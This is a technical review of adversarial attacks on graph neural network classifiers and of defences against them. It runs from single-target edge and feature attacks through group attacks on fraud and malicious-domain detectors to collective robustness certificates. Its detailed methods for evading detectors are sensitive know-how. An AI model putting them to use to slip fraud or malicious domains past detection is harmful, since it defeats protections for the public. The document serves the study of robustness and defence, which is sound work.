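The first bracket depends only on the graph and the second only on the trained weights, hence the name "separation principle". The attacker can maximise each bracket separately by making $v$ proportional to the target's row of $\hat{A}^2$ and $w$ proportional to the difference in weights. Rounding the result to whole flips gives the attack.

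When the attacker can change only the target's own words, the first bracket is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect their ranking. SepAttack then switches the words with the largest useful values of $W_{ic'} - W_{ic^*}$. This is the linear model's exact gradient, which Nettack also uses to choose its feature changes. SepAttack is "gradient-free" in the sense that it reads the gradient from the weights instead of running a backward pass. Its lead over Nettack at five words, 3.5 points or 7 attacks in 200, probably comes from other differences, such as Nettack's separately trained surrogate and its usual restrictions on which words it may add.

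The integrated-gradients attack lost by more. Its averaging helps least with features, because there it can correct only for the bends that ReLU adds. The path it averages over starts from a graph in which every paper contains every word, where the hidden values behave quite differently from those in the real graph. Mafi and colleagues also used only three steps along the path, while Wu and colleagues used 20 to check their scores.

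The running time of 154 seconds seems to be due to the software. Three steps along each of two paths should take six backward passes, which run in a fraction of a second on Cora. The time rose to 524 seconds on Citeseer, which has 2.6 times as many word features, so the program probably repeats the whole calculation for each word.

### Why the 2019 success rates were so much higher

The gap between 13% and nearly 100% for integrated gradients comes mostly from what the attacker was allowed to change. Wu and colleagues let the attack flip edges as well as words, noting that changing words alone is generally not enough. A new edge brings in all of the new neighbour's words at once, while flipping a word changes only one input, which the target's neighbours can outweigh. The 2026 figure is consistent with this, but it is very little evidence of how the attack would do if it could flip edges,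 which no recent benchmark seems to have measured.

Flipping words can still work on poorly connected papers, because the classification of a paper with one link depends heavily on its own words. Ngo and colleagues also ran feature-only versions of five attacks, which succeeded against 94.9% of the targets with the fewest links and 11.9% of those with the most.

Edge attacks show the same dependence on links, which is the main reason the benchmark's figures level off at around 60% on Cora. Across the undefended models, Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD succeeded on average against 88% of Cora papers with one link, 61% with five, 31% with ten and 6% with fourteen. In 2019 Wu and colleagues picked targets as Zügner and colleagues had, by prediction score and at random, and a random Cora paper usually has few links. But the benchmark picks a fifth of its targets from the best-connected nodes. Selecting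 targets partly by degree lowered success rates by 9.8 points on average, and by 26 points for PR-BCD against a GCN on PubMed with three flips.

Differences in attack budget have an effect in the same direction. Zügner and colleagues' budget was large enough to give any paper more false links than real ones, and the budget in Wu and colleagues' tests is unknown. Both 2026 studies allow at most five flips, so a paper with twenty links can gain or lose at most a quarter of that number.

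Retraining and the definition of success matter less. Wu and colleagues retrained the GCN after each attack, but in the benchmark, retraining raised Nettack's average success with one flip only from 27.8% to 32.5%. The 2026 studies count only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack, whereas Wu and colleagues drew 100 random nodes without saying whether they had excluded those already misclassified. Their GCN was about 81% accurate on clean Cora-ML, so up to 19 of those nodes might have been misclassified already. The attack must still have caused the model to misclassify at least 80 or so.

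Success rates also depend on the attacked model's settings. Tuning the models instead of using fixed settings changed success rates by −16 to +19 points, with an average absolute change of 5 points. A two- or three-point lead on one untuned GCN in a single paper is therefore weak evidence that one attack is better than another.

### Removing edges between dissimilar nodes

Wu and colleagues published a defence alongside their attack. They first tested one Cora-ML paper that a GCN misclassified with 0.998 confidence after a Nettack attack. When they let the model learn a weight for each edge during training, it classified the paper correctly with 0.912 confidence. The learned weights were low for most links between papers with few words in common.

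This pointed to what the attacks were doing. On another paper, which had three links, Nettack deleted a link to a paper with similar words and added links to two papers that shared no words with it at all. FGSM's changes followed the same pattern. A defender can look for such links without training anything, by computing the Jaccard similarity of the two papers:

$$J_{uv} = \frac{\text{words in both papers}}{\text{words in at least one of them}}.$$

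If one paper has the words "graph", "node" and "edge" and the other has "node" and "protein", they share one word out of four, and $J = 0.25$. The defence removes every edge with $J = 0$ before training. It needs one pass over the existing edges, and it changed accuracy on the clean graphs by 0.2 points or less. Wu and colleagues discarded runs with unusually low accuracy from that comparison because the results varied so much.

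The table shows the share of the 40 attacked nodes that the model classified correctly.

| Attack | Cora-ML: no defence | Cora-ML: edges removed | Citeseer: no defence | Citeseer: edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.5% | 62.5% | 2.5% | 82.5% |
| JSMA | 0% | 77.5% | 5% | 77.5% |
| Nettack | 2.5% | 60% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| IG-JSMA | 0% | 75% | 2.5% | 80% |

Under IG-JSMA, 30 of the 40 Cora-ML nodes recovered. But the attacks were designed without knowledge of the filter, and their objectives did not discourage links that it would remove. The 2026 benchmark found much less protection, even though its attackers also had no knowledge of the defences. The next table shows the percentage of targets that each model misclassified after one flip and retraining, averaged over the seven attacks. The averages in the first row are calculated from the benchmark's figures for each attack.

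| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defence | 29.4 | 29.9 | 30.3 |
| GCN, dissimilar edges removed | 24.0 | 26.7 | 29.0 |
| RUNG | 18.8 | 19.0 | over the time limit |
| GNNGuard | 8.2 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

The filter helped least on PubMed, perhaps because its papers have only 500 possible word features, so two papers on different subjects are more likely to share one. GNNGuard (2020) develops the same idea by estimating how relevant each neighbour is at every layer, giving dissimilar neighbours less weight and pruning the weakest links. RUNG (2024) removes or reduces the influence of links between nodes with very different features.

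Defences based on similarity depend on homophily, and on graphs without it a low error rate can be meaningless. On Chameleon, the other Wikipedia graph, GNNGuard removed every edge, so attacks on edges could not affect the model, and Ngo and colleagues recorded a success rate of zero for all seven attacks.

### Training on attacked graphs

Xu and colleagues defended the GCN by attacking it while it was still learning, a method called adversarial training. It reverses the order of their min-max attack, so that the model now answers the attacker:

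$$\min_{W}\ \max_{s}\ -\sum_i f_i(s, W).$$

With the cross-entropy version of $f_i$, the attack increases the ordinary training loss and training reduces it. In each of 1,000 rounds, the projected-gradient attack takes 20 steps against the current weights, and the model then takes one training step on the attacked graph. Xu and colleagues doubled the number of hidden values per node from 16 to 32 because the model has a harder function to learn.

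With flips equal to 5% of the edges, adversarial training cut the attacked model's error rate from 28.0% to 22.0% on Cora and from 36.0% to 32.2% on Citeseer. Errors on the clean graphs barely changed. The defence therefore removed about three-fifths of the error the attack had added on Cora and just over half on Citeseer.

It worked only near the budget used in training. The columns below show the percentage of Cora test papers that each model misclassified.

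| Attacker's budget (share of edges) | Ordinary training | Trained at 5% | Trained at 10% | Trained at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 18.1 | 18.2 | 19.0 | 21.3 |
| 5% | 27.9 | 22.0 | 23.9 | 26.5 |
| 10% | 32.7 | 32.1 | 26.4 | 31.0 |
| 20% | 40.2 | 40.1 | 36.3 | 33.5 |

Training against a 5% attack gave a model almost no extra protection when the attacker could flip 10%. A model trained at 20% scored three points lower on the clean graph and withstood a 10% attack less well than one trained at 10%. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's budget therefore has no obviously right budget to train against.

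Mafi and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Lukas Gosch and colleagues, which found that the usual evaluation of adversarial training is biased because the test nodes are already part of the graph during training. A model that has seen the clean graph can partly memorise it and look robust without having learned to resist changes. Ngo and colleagues left adversarial training out of their benchmark because it needs a clean graph to train on, which a defender facing a poisoning attack usually doesn't have.

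### Attacks that know the defence

Anyone testing a defence must decide what the attacker knows about it. Wu and colleagues' attacker did not know that a filter would be applied after the attack. An adaptive attacker designs the attack around the defence. For example, if a filter deletes links between papers with no words in common, an adaptive attacker considers only links that the filter would keep.

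Mujkanovic and colleagues built adaptive attacks against seven popular defences, including the Jaccard filter and GNNGuard. Most were no better than an undefended GCN, or only marginally better. The original evaluations had tested each defence against attacks designed for a different model. The Jaccard filter's recovery from 0% to 75% is therefore an upper limit on how much it helps, reached only when the attacker is unaware of it. This objection applies less to Xu and colleagues' adversarial training, since they describe their test attacks as running against the robust model itself.

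The 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues partly conflicts with this. They ran PR-BCD both against a stand-in GCN and directly against the defended models, and found only marginal differences. They left out attacks designed to get around a particular defence, arguing that real attackers and defenders rarely know each other's methods. Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend such attacks. A standard optimiser can fail against a defended model simply because the defence makes gradients uninformative, so a small difference between the two versions of PR-BCD isn't strong evidence of robustness. GNNGuard's low error rates in the benchmark show that it resists attacks that aren't designed to get around it.

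The benchmark's simplest attack adds random links to well-connected nodes and uses no model. Against defended models on the citation networks, it had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 settings without retraining and 18 of 45 with it. Against GRAND, a defence that trains a model to give consistent predictions when it randomly drops nodes' features, it came first in 26 of 30 settings. Ngo and colleagues suggest that many defences are designed for the kinds of change that optimised attacks make and generalise badly to cruder ones. Where this simple attack beats a gradient attack, the gradient attack's success rate understates how vulnerable the defence is in the worst case.

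The newest defence comes with SepAttack. For an attack on the whole graph with continuous feature changes, Mafi and colleagues proved that the change that moves the linear model's scores most is

$$\Delta X^* = \delta\,v_1 w_1^\top,$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the attack, $v_1$ gives each node a share proportional to $\sqrt{d_i+1}$, and $w_1$ is the combination of features to which the trained weights respond most strongly. Their defence, SepAT, adds a penalty to the training loss whenever adding or subtracting $\Delta X^*$ changes the model's output. Both directions matter because ReLU treats increases and decreases differently. Penalising large weights instead would not help, since smaller weights shrink the margins as much as they shrink the attack. The formula gives the attack directly, so training doesn't need the 20 inner steps of Xu and colleagues' method.

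Under SepAttack at $\delta = 10$, SepAT raised accuracy from 16.0% to 41.3% on Cora and from 15.4% to 33.2% on Citeseer, but only from 40.6% to 42.6% on PubMed. It lowered accuracy on the clean graphs by 0.5 to 2.2 points. This test used the same attack as the training, and Mafi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try adaptive attacks that push the features in other directions. SepAT also covers only features, so it does not yet address the edge attacks that cause most of the damage.

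### One target, one graph

All the single-target tests from 2019 to 2026, whatever their tuning or budget, attack one target, record the result, and reset the graph before moving on to the next. A success rate of 60% on 50 targets therefore comes from 50 different altered graphs, each with one target. It doesn't measure how many of the 50 the model would misclassify on a single graph containing all the changes. Two of the targets may cite each other, but under this procedure that has no effect on the score.

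Testing each target separately is the right measurement for an attacker who cares about one paper or one account. Someone trying to get a whole group of linked accounts past a detector needs all the flips in place at once, and flips that work separately may not work together. The tests on whole graphs do apply all the flips at once, but they report a single error rate over every test node and don't separate linked nodes from isolated ones. An attack could therefore do much better on scattered targets than on connected ones without changing that rate.

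## What do attacks designed for groups do differently, and are groups easier or harder to attack?

Attacking one target at a time can backfire on a cluster, a set of targets that are linked or lie within two steps of each other, because a change that helps misclassify one target may make another harder to misclassify. The simplest remedy is a joint attack, which sums the losses of all the targets and uses one shared budget. Xu and colleagues' projected-gradient attack already sums over every node, so the only change needed is to sum over the target set $T$ instead.

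The running example shows how this changes the attacker's choice. Paper $v$ is linked to $a$ and $b$, $a$ is also linked to $c$, and $x$ belongs to the other class. Suppose $v$, $a$ and $b$ are all targets, and the attacker can add one link to $x$. The table gives the change in each target's margin in the linear model.

| Edge added | $v$ | $a$ | $b$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ to $x$ | −0.47 | −0.20 | −0.25 | −0.92 |
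| $a$ to $x$ | −0.20 | −0.47 | −0.02 | −0.69 |
| $b$ to $x$ | −0.28 | −0.02 | −0.58 | −0.89 |

(The totals come from unrounded figures.) An attacker who cares only about $b$ should link $b$ to $x$. Linking $v$ to $x$ is slightly better for attacking all three targets, because $v$ is next to both of the others. Each edge here helps the attacker with every target, since all three papers have the same true class. If $a$ belonged to the same class as $x$, the link from $v$ would push $a$ towards its correct class, and the sum would include that effect.

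None of the group studies described below runs the projected-gradient attack this way on connected targets. One uses the attack on a cluster, but on one node at a time. Xu and colleagues' experiments sum over the whole graph, so they don't show how well the attack works on linked targets. It is therefore unclear how much of a specialised group attack's advantage comes from its design and how much from counting all the targets.

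### MintA: a node and its neighbours

*Multi-Instance Adversarial Attack on GNN-Based Malicious Domain Detection* (Nazzal, Khalil and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who owns many internet domains and wants a detector to classify as many of them as possible as benign. The detector is a GNN that classifies domains using their names and their links to other domains, IP addresses and client computers. The attacker knows only its own part of the graph. It queries the detector for the labels of 600 domains and trains a linear surrogate model on them.

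For each of its nodes $i$, the attack, called MintA, looks for a feature change $\delta_i$ that maximises a weighted sum of the loss at $i$ and the losses at its neighbours:

$$\max_{\delta_i}\ \alpha L_i(\delta_i) + \beta \sum_{j \in N(i)} \frac{1}{d_j} L_j(\delta_i).$$

Here $N(i)$ contains the attacker's nodes linked to $i$, $d_j$ is the number of links of node $j$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two parts. MintA is only partly a joint attack, because it changes the nodes one at a time and each change accounts only for immediate neighbours. Nazzal and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could optimise all the nodes together, but argue that effects on direct neighbours will spread through the rest of the group.

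The loss measures how far a change moves the surrogate's scores. In the linear model, changing node $i$'s features by $\delta$ moves its scores in proportion to $W^\top\delta$, so the attacker maximises $\lVert W^\top \delta \rVert^2$ for a fixed length of $\delta$. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

$$WW^\top \delta = \lambda \delta,$$

which means that $\delta$ must be an eigenvector of $WW^\top$, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. The loss at such a point is $\lambda$ times the squared length of $\delta$, so the best choice is the eigenvector with the largest $\lambda$. No search is necessary.

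This solution depends only on $W$, so it is the same for every node. It is also the direction that Mafi and colleagues' formula gives for an attack on the whole graph. Because the loss is a squared length, $\delta$ and $-\delta$ give the same loss, although one may make a domain look harmless and the other more suspicious. The formulas do not determine which sign to use.

MintA computes a further eigenvector $e_j$ for each neighbour, after adjusting the weights for the information that neighbour already receives, and combines them all:

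$$\delta_i = \alpha e_i + \beta\sum_{j} d_j e_j.$$

The objective uses the degree factor $1/d_j$, but the solution uses $d_j$. If one neighbour has 2 links and another has 10, the objective gives the first five times the weight of the second, while the solution does the reverse. The proof about bystanders, described next, uses $1/d_j$, so the $d_j$ in the solution is probably a misprint. Even with $1/d_j$, averaging the best direction for each node does not generally give the best direction for the average loss, and Nazzal and colleagues present the solution as approximate.

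The proof concerns bystanders, which are domains that belong to other people but have links to the attacker's. Its conclusion is that a change designed for a node and its neighbours affects a bystander less than a change designed for the node alone. The proof treats the change for the node alone as a vector of length 1, and the change for the group as a weighted average of several such vectors that point in different directions. The average is shorter, so the message that reaches the bystander is weaker. The effect is therefore smaller only because the change is smaller. If the attacker scaled both changes up to use the whole feature budget, the two messages would be equally strong. The proof also assumes that the node and its neighbours have equal numbers of links.

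In the experiment, an attack on 100 domains caused the detector to flag about 7 of the 67 direct neighbours it had previously passed, and to pass about 29 of the 266 it had previously flagged. Nazzal and colleagues consider these effects moderate. They also ran the integrated-gradients attack on one domain at a time, but measured its harm to bystanders using different targets, 100 domains with no links to each other, so the experiments don't test the claim directly.

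### How well MintA worked

Since no data on a real attacker's domains were available, Nazzal and colleagues used two substitutes. They registered the domains in the "created" groups themselves, and drew the "sampled" groups from connected domains already labelled malicious. The success rate below is the share of previously flagged domains that the detector passed after the attack, and the negative flip rate is the share of previously passed domains that it then flagged. The last column is calculated from the others. The edges in the table join domains that share a parent domain.

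| Group and change | Flagged before, of 100 | Success rate | Negative flip rate | Flagged after, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Created, features | 29.6 | 80% | 13% | 15 |
| Created, features and edges | 29.6 | 80% | 9% | 12 |
| Sampled, features | 93.3 | 77% | 20% | 23 |
| Sampled, features and edges | 93.3 | 82% | 8% | 17 |

The two feature attacks have similar success rates but different effects. On the created group, the attack only halved the number of flagged domains, because it also caused 9 previously safe domains to be flagged. On the sampled group, it cut the number by three-quarters, and the 20% negative flip rate amounts to about one safe domain becoming flagged.

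The sampled group is better evidence than the created domains. In comments published with the paper, the referees objected that the detector missed 70% of the created domains before any attack, and that the researchers had themselves labeled them malicious. Those domains hosted nothing harmful, so the detector was arguably right not to flag them.

MintA had a higher success rate and a lower negative flip rate than the integrated-gradients attack when both changed features. It also did better on both measures than the projected-gradient attack when both changed edges. The two other attacks each targeted one domain at a time. The referees doubted that the integrated-gradients attack was a fair baseline, because the experiment dropped the limits that Wu and colleagues had placed on changes to the graph and features. MintA's lead also doesn't show that its eigenvector solution matters, since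 a plain joint attack might have done as well.

### One new node for several targets

Other group attacks add new nodes, such as fake accounts, instead of changing the existing nodes and links. The attacker chooses each new node's features and links, and can link one new node to several targets so that it passes the same features to all of them.

The linear model shows when this sharing works. If a new node $u$ has features $x_u$, its own contribution to the lead of a wrong class $c'$ over the true class $c$ at target $t$ is

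$$[\hat{A}^2]_{tu}\; x_u \cdot (W_{c'} - W_c).$$

The ideal neighbour's features depend on the target's class and the wrong class the attacker wants, but not on which node is the target. Targets in the same class can therefore share one ideal neighbour if the attacker wants to push them into the same wrong class. Linked targets in a homophilous graph usually have the same class, and a detector with two classes has only one wrong class for each target. But sharing weakens each link, because the factor $1/\sqrt{d_u+1}$ in its weight falls from 0.71 with one target to 0.5 with three.

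Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, tested this with G-NIA, an attack that adds just one node. They train a neural network to produce the new node's features from the surrogate's representation of the targets and the classes involved. A second network scores the targets and their direct neighbours as places to attach it. The loss is the sum of the targets' margins. For a group, the network receives the average of the targets' representations.

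Each group had three targets, at most two steps apart. The table gives the percentage of targets that a GCN misclassified. The Reddit graph connects about 10,000 posts, and the ogbn-products graph links products that customers buy together.

| Graph | One target: no attack | One target: G-NIA | Three targets: no attack | Three targets: G-NIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 8.15 | 99.90 | 3.89 | 92.62 |
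| ogbn-products | 21.01 | 98.76 | 16.28 | 95.42 |
| Citeseer | 22.04 | 85.55 | 19.70 | 63.51 |

On the first two graphs, one new node did nearly as well against three targets as against one. On Citeseer, it caused far fewer of the targets to be misclassified. The new node there represents a paper that could contain only a limited number of words, so the attack could not make up for the weaker links by using stronger features. Tao and colleagues also attribute the drop to this limit, which they did not relax for groups. Adding a paper with randomly chosen features and links lowered the error rate on Citeseer from 19.70% to 16.49%.

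The attacker had one link for a single target, but up to about 11 for three targets on Reddit and up to about 13 on Citeseer. The experiment therefore shows that one new node can be used to attack a group, but not that a group needs fewer links. Tao and colleagues also didn't test groups of three unconnected targets, so their results don't show whether being close together helped.

### Grouping targets that respond alike

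*Cluster Attack* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2021) uses "cluster" to mean a set of targets that respond to the same kind of new node, whether or not edges connect them. The attack links each target to exactly one new node and doesn't link the new nodes to each other. Choosing the links therefore means dividing the targets into groups, one for each new node.

1. For each target separately, search for the features of a new neighbour that would do most to make the model misclassify it. The search uses only the model's answers to a limited number of queries.
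2. Treat those features as the target's position in space, and use a standard method, k-means, to group targets that lie close together.
3. Give each group a new node with the average of its members' positions as its features, then refine those features against the joint loss.

The paper calls a target's position its "adversarial vulnerability". In the linear model, targets with the same true and desired classes would have the same position, apart from the effect of any cap on features. Grouping is therefore most useful when the targets belong to different classes or the model isn't linear.

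Wang and colleagues drew their targets at random and used four new nodes in their main tests. The table shows the share of targets that the model assigned to the attacker's chosen class.

| Graph and attack | 3 targets | 5 targets | 7 targets | 10 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, Cluster Attack | 99% | 93% | 84% | 72% |
| Cora, best rival | 68% | 73% | 72% | 70% |
| Citeseer, Cluster Attack | 100% | 89% | 80% | 70% |
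| Citeseer, best rival | 86% | 76% | 72% | 67% |

Each target could have its own new node when there were three targets, but with ten, at least some had to share, and the method's lead over the best rival shrank to two or three points. Sharing alone caused this drop, since few targets drawn at random will be neighbours. The method's theoretical guarantee also leaves out how one target's new node affects other targets two or more steps away, which is the effect that matters in a connected group.

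The loss can include a term that penalises changes to the predictions of the targets' direct neighbours. As Wang and colleagues raised the term's weight, more of those neighbours kept their labels. The term protects non-target nodes directly, whereas MintA's proof relies on their being protected as a side effect.

### MonTi: planning for a whole gang

*Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2025) is the most direct study of connected targets. Its groups are fake news articles that the same person shared, fake reviews by one user or for one product in the same month, and insurance claims that experts had grouped together. The attack, MonTi, adds new nodes to make a fraud detector classify the whole group as legitimate. Its loss averages the clipped margin over the targets, which stops counting a target once the detector classifies it as legitimate.

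Earlier attacks of this kind usually add one node at a time and choose its links before adding the next. MonTi generates all the new nodes at once. It feeds the targets, up to 128 other nodes within two steps of them, and blank placeholders for the new nodes into a transformer, a neural network that relates every item in its input to every other. It uses the output to generate each new node's features and score every possible link, then keeps the highest-scoring links that fit the budget. One new node can therefore receive many links and another only a few.

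Choi and colleagues designed the attack using a GCN and tested it on three fraud detectors. The table gives the percentage of fake articles that each detector classified as genuine on GossipCop-S, a network of 16,488 news articles.

| Detector | No attack | Cluster Attack | G-NIA | MonTi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 48.0 | 57.1 | 60.7 | 88.4 |
| PC-GNN | 55.6 | 61.8 | 66.3 | 89.4 |
| GAGA | 21.7 | 22.1 | 25.8 | 41.3 |

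MonTi's results were less consistent on the other two networks, reviews and insurance claims. On reviews, it raised PC-GNN's error rate from 59.1% to 94.2%, but GAGA's only from 28.0% to 29.6%. On insurance claims, it raised CARE-GNN's rate by just 2.2 percentage points. GAGA groups neighbours by their known labels, summarises each group, and treats the attacker's nodes as unlabelled, which limits their influence.

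Choi and colleagues also removed parts of MonTi one at a time. Replacing its features with those of random existing nodes cut CARE-GNN's error rate on GossipCop-S from 88.8% to 78.2%, and replacing its links with random ones cut it to 79.6%. Giving every new node the same number of links lowered it by only 1.5 points, so varying the number of links per node explains little of MonTi's lead. Even the version with random links beat G-NIA by 19 points, so either MonTi's learned features or differences in how the methods search probably matter more.

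### Are connected targets easier or harder to attack?

Whether groups are easier or harder to attack depends on how the budget is set. With the same total budget, misclassifying a whole group can't be easier than misclassifying its hardest member, because any graph that defeats the group also defeats that member. With a separate budget for each target, attacking a group together can take fewer changes than attacking its members one by one, since one edge can affect several targets. None of the four studies compares a connected group with an equal number of unconnected targets on the same budget, which would be the fairest test.

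Some attacks clearly work less well on groups. When the victim was a GCN on GossipCop-S, 46.7% of the fake articles passed as real without an attack. That share fell to 43.7% after Cluster Attack and to 42.9% after TDGIA, another attack that adds nodes in sequence, so both attacks were counterproductive. New nodes that misled the detector about one article may have reinforced its correct prediction for others. Another possible cause is the graph, which is much denser than those the two attacks were designed for, with an average of about 470 links per article.

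MonTi's effect, by contrast, grew with the size of the gang. The next table groups the gangs on GossipCop-S by the number of targets plus their direct neighbours and shows the percentage of targets that the detectors misclassified.

| Targets plus neighbours | CARE-GNN: before | CARE-GNN: after | GAGA: before | GAGA: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 48.0 | 58.7 | 16.4 | 28.0 |
| 11 to 1,000 | 51.3 | 83.4 | 11.6 | 28.0 |
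| More than 1,000 | 55.0 | 98.7 | 28.7 | 56.1 |

The budget also grew with gang size. Choi and colleagues allowed new nodes equal to 5% of the count in the first column, with a minimum of one and a cap based on the average gang. By their formula, the smallest gangs got one new node with at most nine links, while the largest got at least 50 new nodes with up to 47 links each. Relative to the neighbourhood, though, the smallest gangs had the larger budget, since one new node among ten is 10%. The trend may reflect the size of the budget, a real weakness of large gangs, or both. In a separate test on the same network, error rates rose steeply as the budget grew and then levelled off.

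MonTi can link a new node to a neighbour shared by several targets and reach them all through it, but this seems to have contributed little to its success. When Choi and colleagues let new nodes link only to targets and to each other, error rates fell by 0.6 points for CARE-GNN, 0.9 for PC-GNN and 3.0 for GAGA. The links between targets remained, so a new node attached to one target could still affect the others.

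Nazzal and colleagues also found that attacks work better with larger groups. As they increased the attacker's share of a 4,000-node graph from 50 domains to 1,000, the success rate rose and the negative flip rate fell, though the gains were smaller than the growth in the group. They attribute the gains to the falling influence of other people's domains, which the attacker can't see or control. This would be a real advantage of connected groups, because a target surrounded by the attacker's own nodes receives less information from nodes outside the group. But the experiment also changed the features of more nodes as the group grew, so here too the size of the attack rose with the size of the target.

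MonTi barely changed the error rate on non-target nodes, which went from 18.72% to 18.65% for CARE-GNN on GossipCop-S. But that rate is an average over all the non-target test nodes, so it could hide substantial damage to the few nodes next to a gang.

### Guarantees for many predictions at once

A failed attack doesn't prove that a group is safe, since a better attack might succeed. A robustness certificate proves that no attack within a given budget can change a prediction. Until recently, certificates covered one node at a time. Adding up their results assumes that the attacker can change the graph differently for each target, which makes a model look weaker than it is.

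Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, instead require the attacker to use one altered graph. They start from an existing certificate for each node $n$, which gives the smallest number of changes $p_n$ that it can't rule out as enough to change the prediction. Changes outside the part of the graph $R(n)$ that the model uses for node $n$ don't count. If $b_m$ is the number of features changed at node $m$, and $r$ is the total budget, the worst case is

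$$\max_{b,\,z}\ \sum_{n \in T} z_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{m \in R(n)} b_m \ge p_n z_n, \quad \sum_m b_m \le r,$$

where $z_n$ is 1 if node $n$ loses its guarantee and 0 if not. All the other targets are certain to keep their predictions. Solving this exactly takes too long on large graphs, so Schuchardt and colleagues let the variables take fractional values. That can only make the attacker look stronger, so the guarantee still holds.

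Suppose four targets each have $p_n = 2$ and the attacker can make two changes. Single-node certificates guarantee none of the four predictions. If the targets' neighbourhoods don't overlap, the two changes can threaten only one target, so the collective certificate guarantees the other three. If all four neighbourhoods share a node, two changes there count against every target, and the collective certificate guarantees none. The collective certificate therefore guarantees the least for clusters, where neighbourhoods overlap.

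The certificate counts changes without considering their direction. If two changes would fool one target but reinforce the correct prediction for another, the certificate counts them against both targets. A cluster may therefore have more safe predictions than the certificate can show.

The gains are large when the targets are spread across a whole graph. On Citeseer, the average budget of feature deletions that the method could certify rose from 7.18 to 351.73. This average gives more weight to budgets at which more nodes are safe. The calculation took 0.29 seconds. But the method helps little against added edges, which attackers tend to prefer. An attacker who can add any edge can bring any node within two steps of any target, so every $R(n)$ becomes the whole graph.

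*Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to attacks that add new nodes, each with a limited number of links. The model classifies many copies of the graph with random nodes and edges deleted, and takes a majority vote. A message from a new node can reach a target only if no node or edge on its path is deleted. The proof makes the worst-case assumption that any message that reaches the target changes the prediction in that copy. A target is safe if the chance of at least one message reaching it is less than half the gap between the vote shares of the top two classes.

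For instance, suppose a message along a direct link gets through 10% of the time and the gap is 0.6. Three links from new nodes give a chance of $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.27$, which is below half the gap (0.3), so the guarantee holds. Four links give 0.34, and it fails. An attacker with 100 new nodes and one link each could therefore break the guarantee for any single target like this, so a node-by-node certificate can't guarantee any of them. But the same 100 links can break the guarantee for only 25 such targets at once, if we ignore the much weaker messages that take two steps.

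The collective certificate helps because the attacker has to spread its links over many targets. On Citeseer, with new nodes equal to 5% of the graph, Lai and colleagues used it to raise the share of nodes with a guarantee from 0.0% to 81.2%, in under a minute of computation. But in the example, an attacker who targets only one gang of 25 has enough links for all of them, so the collective certificate guarantees none.
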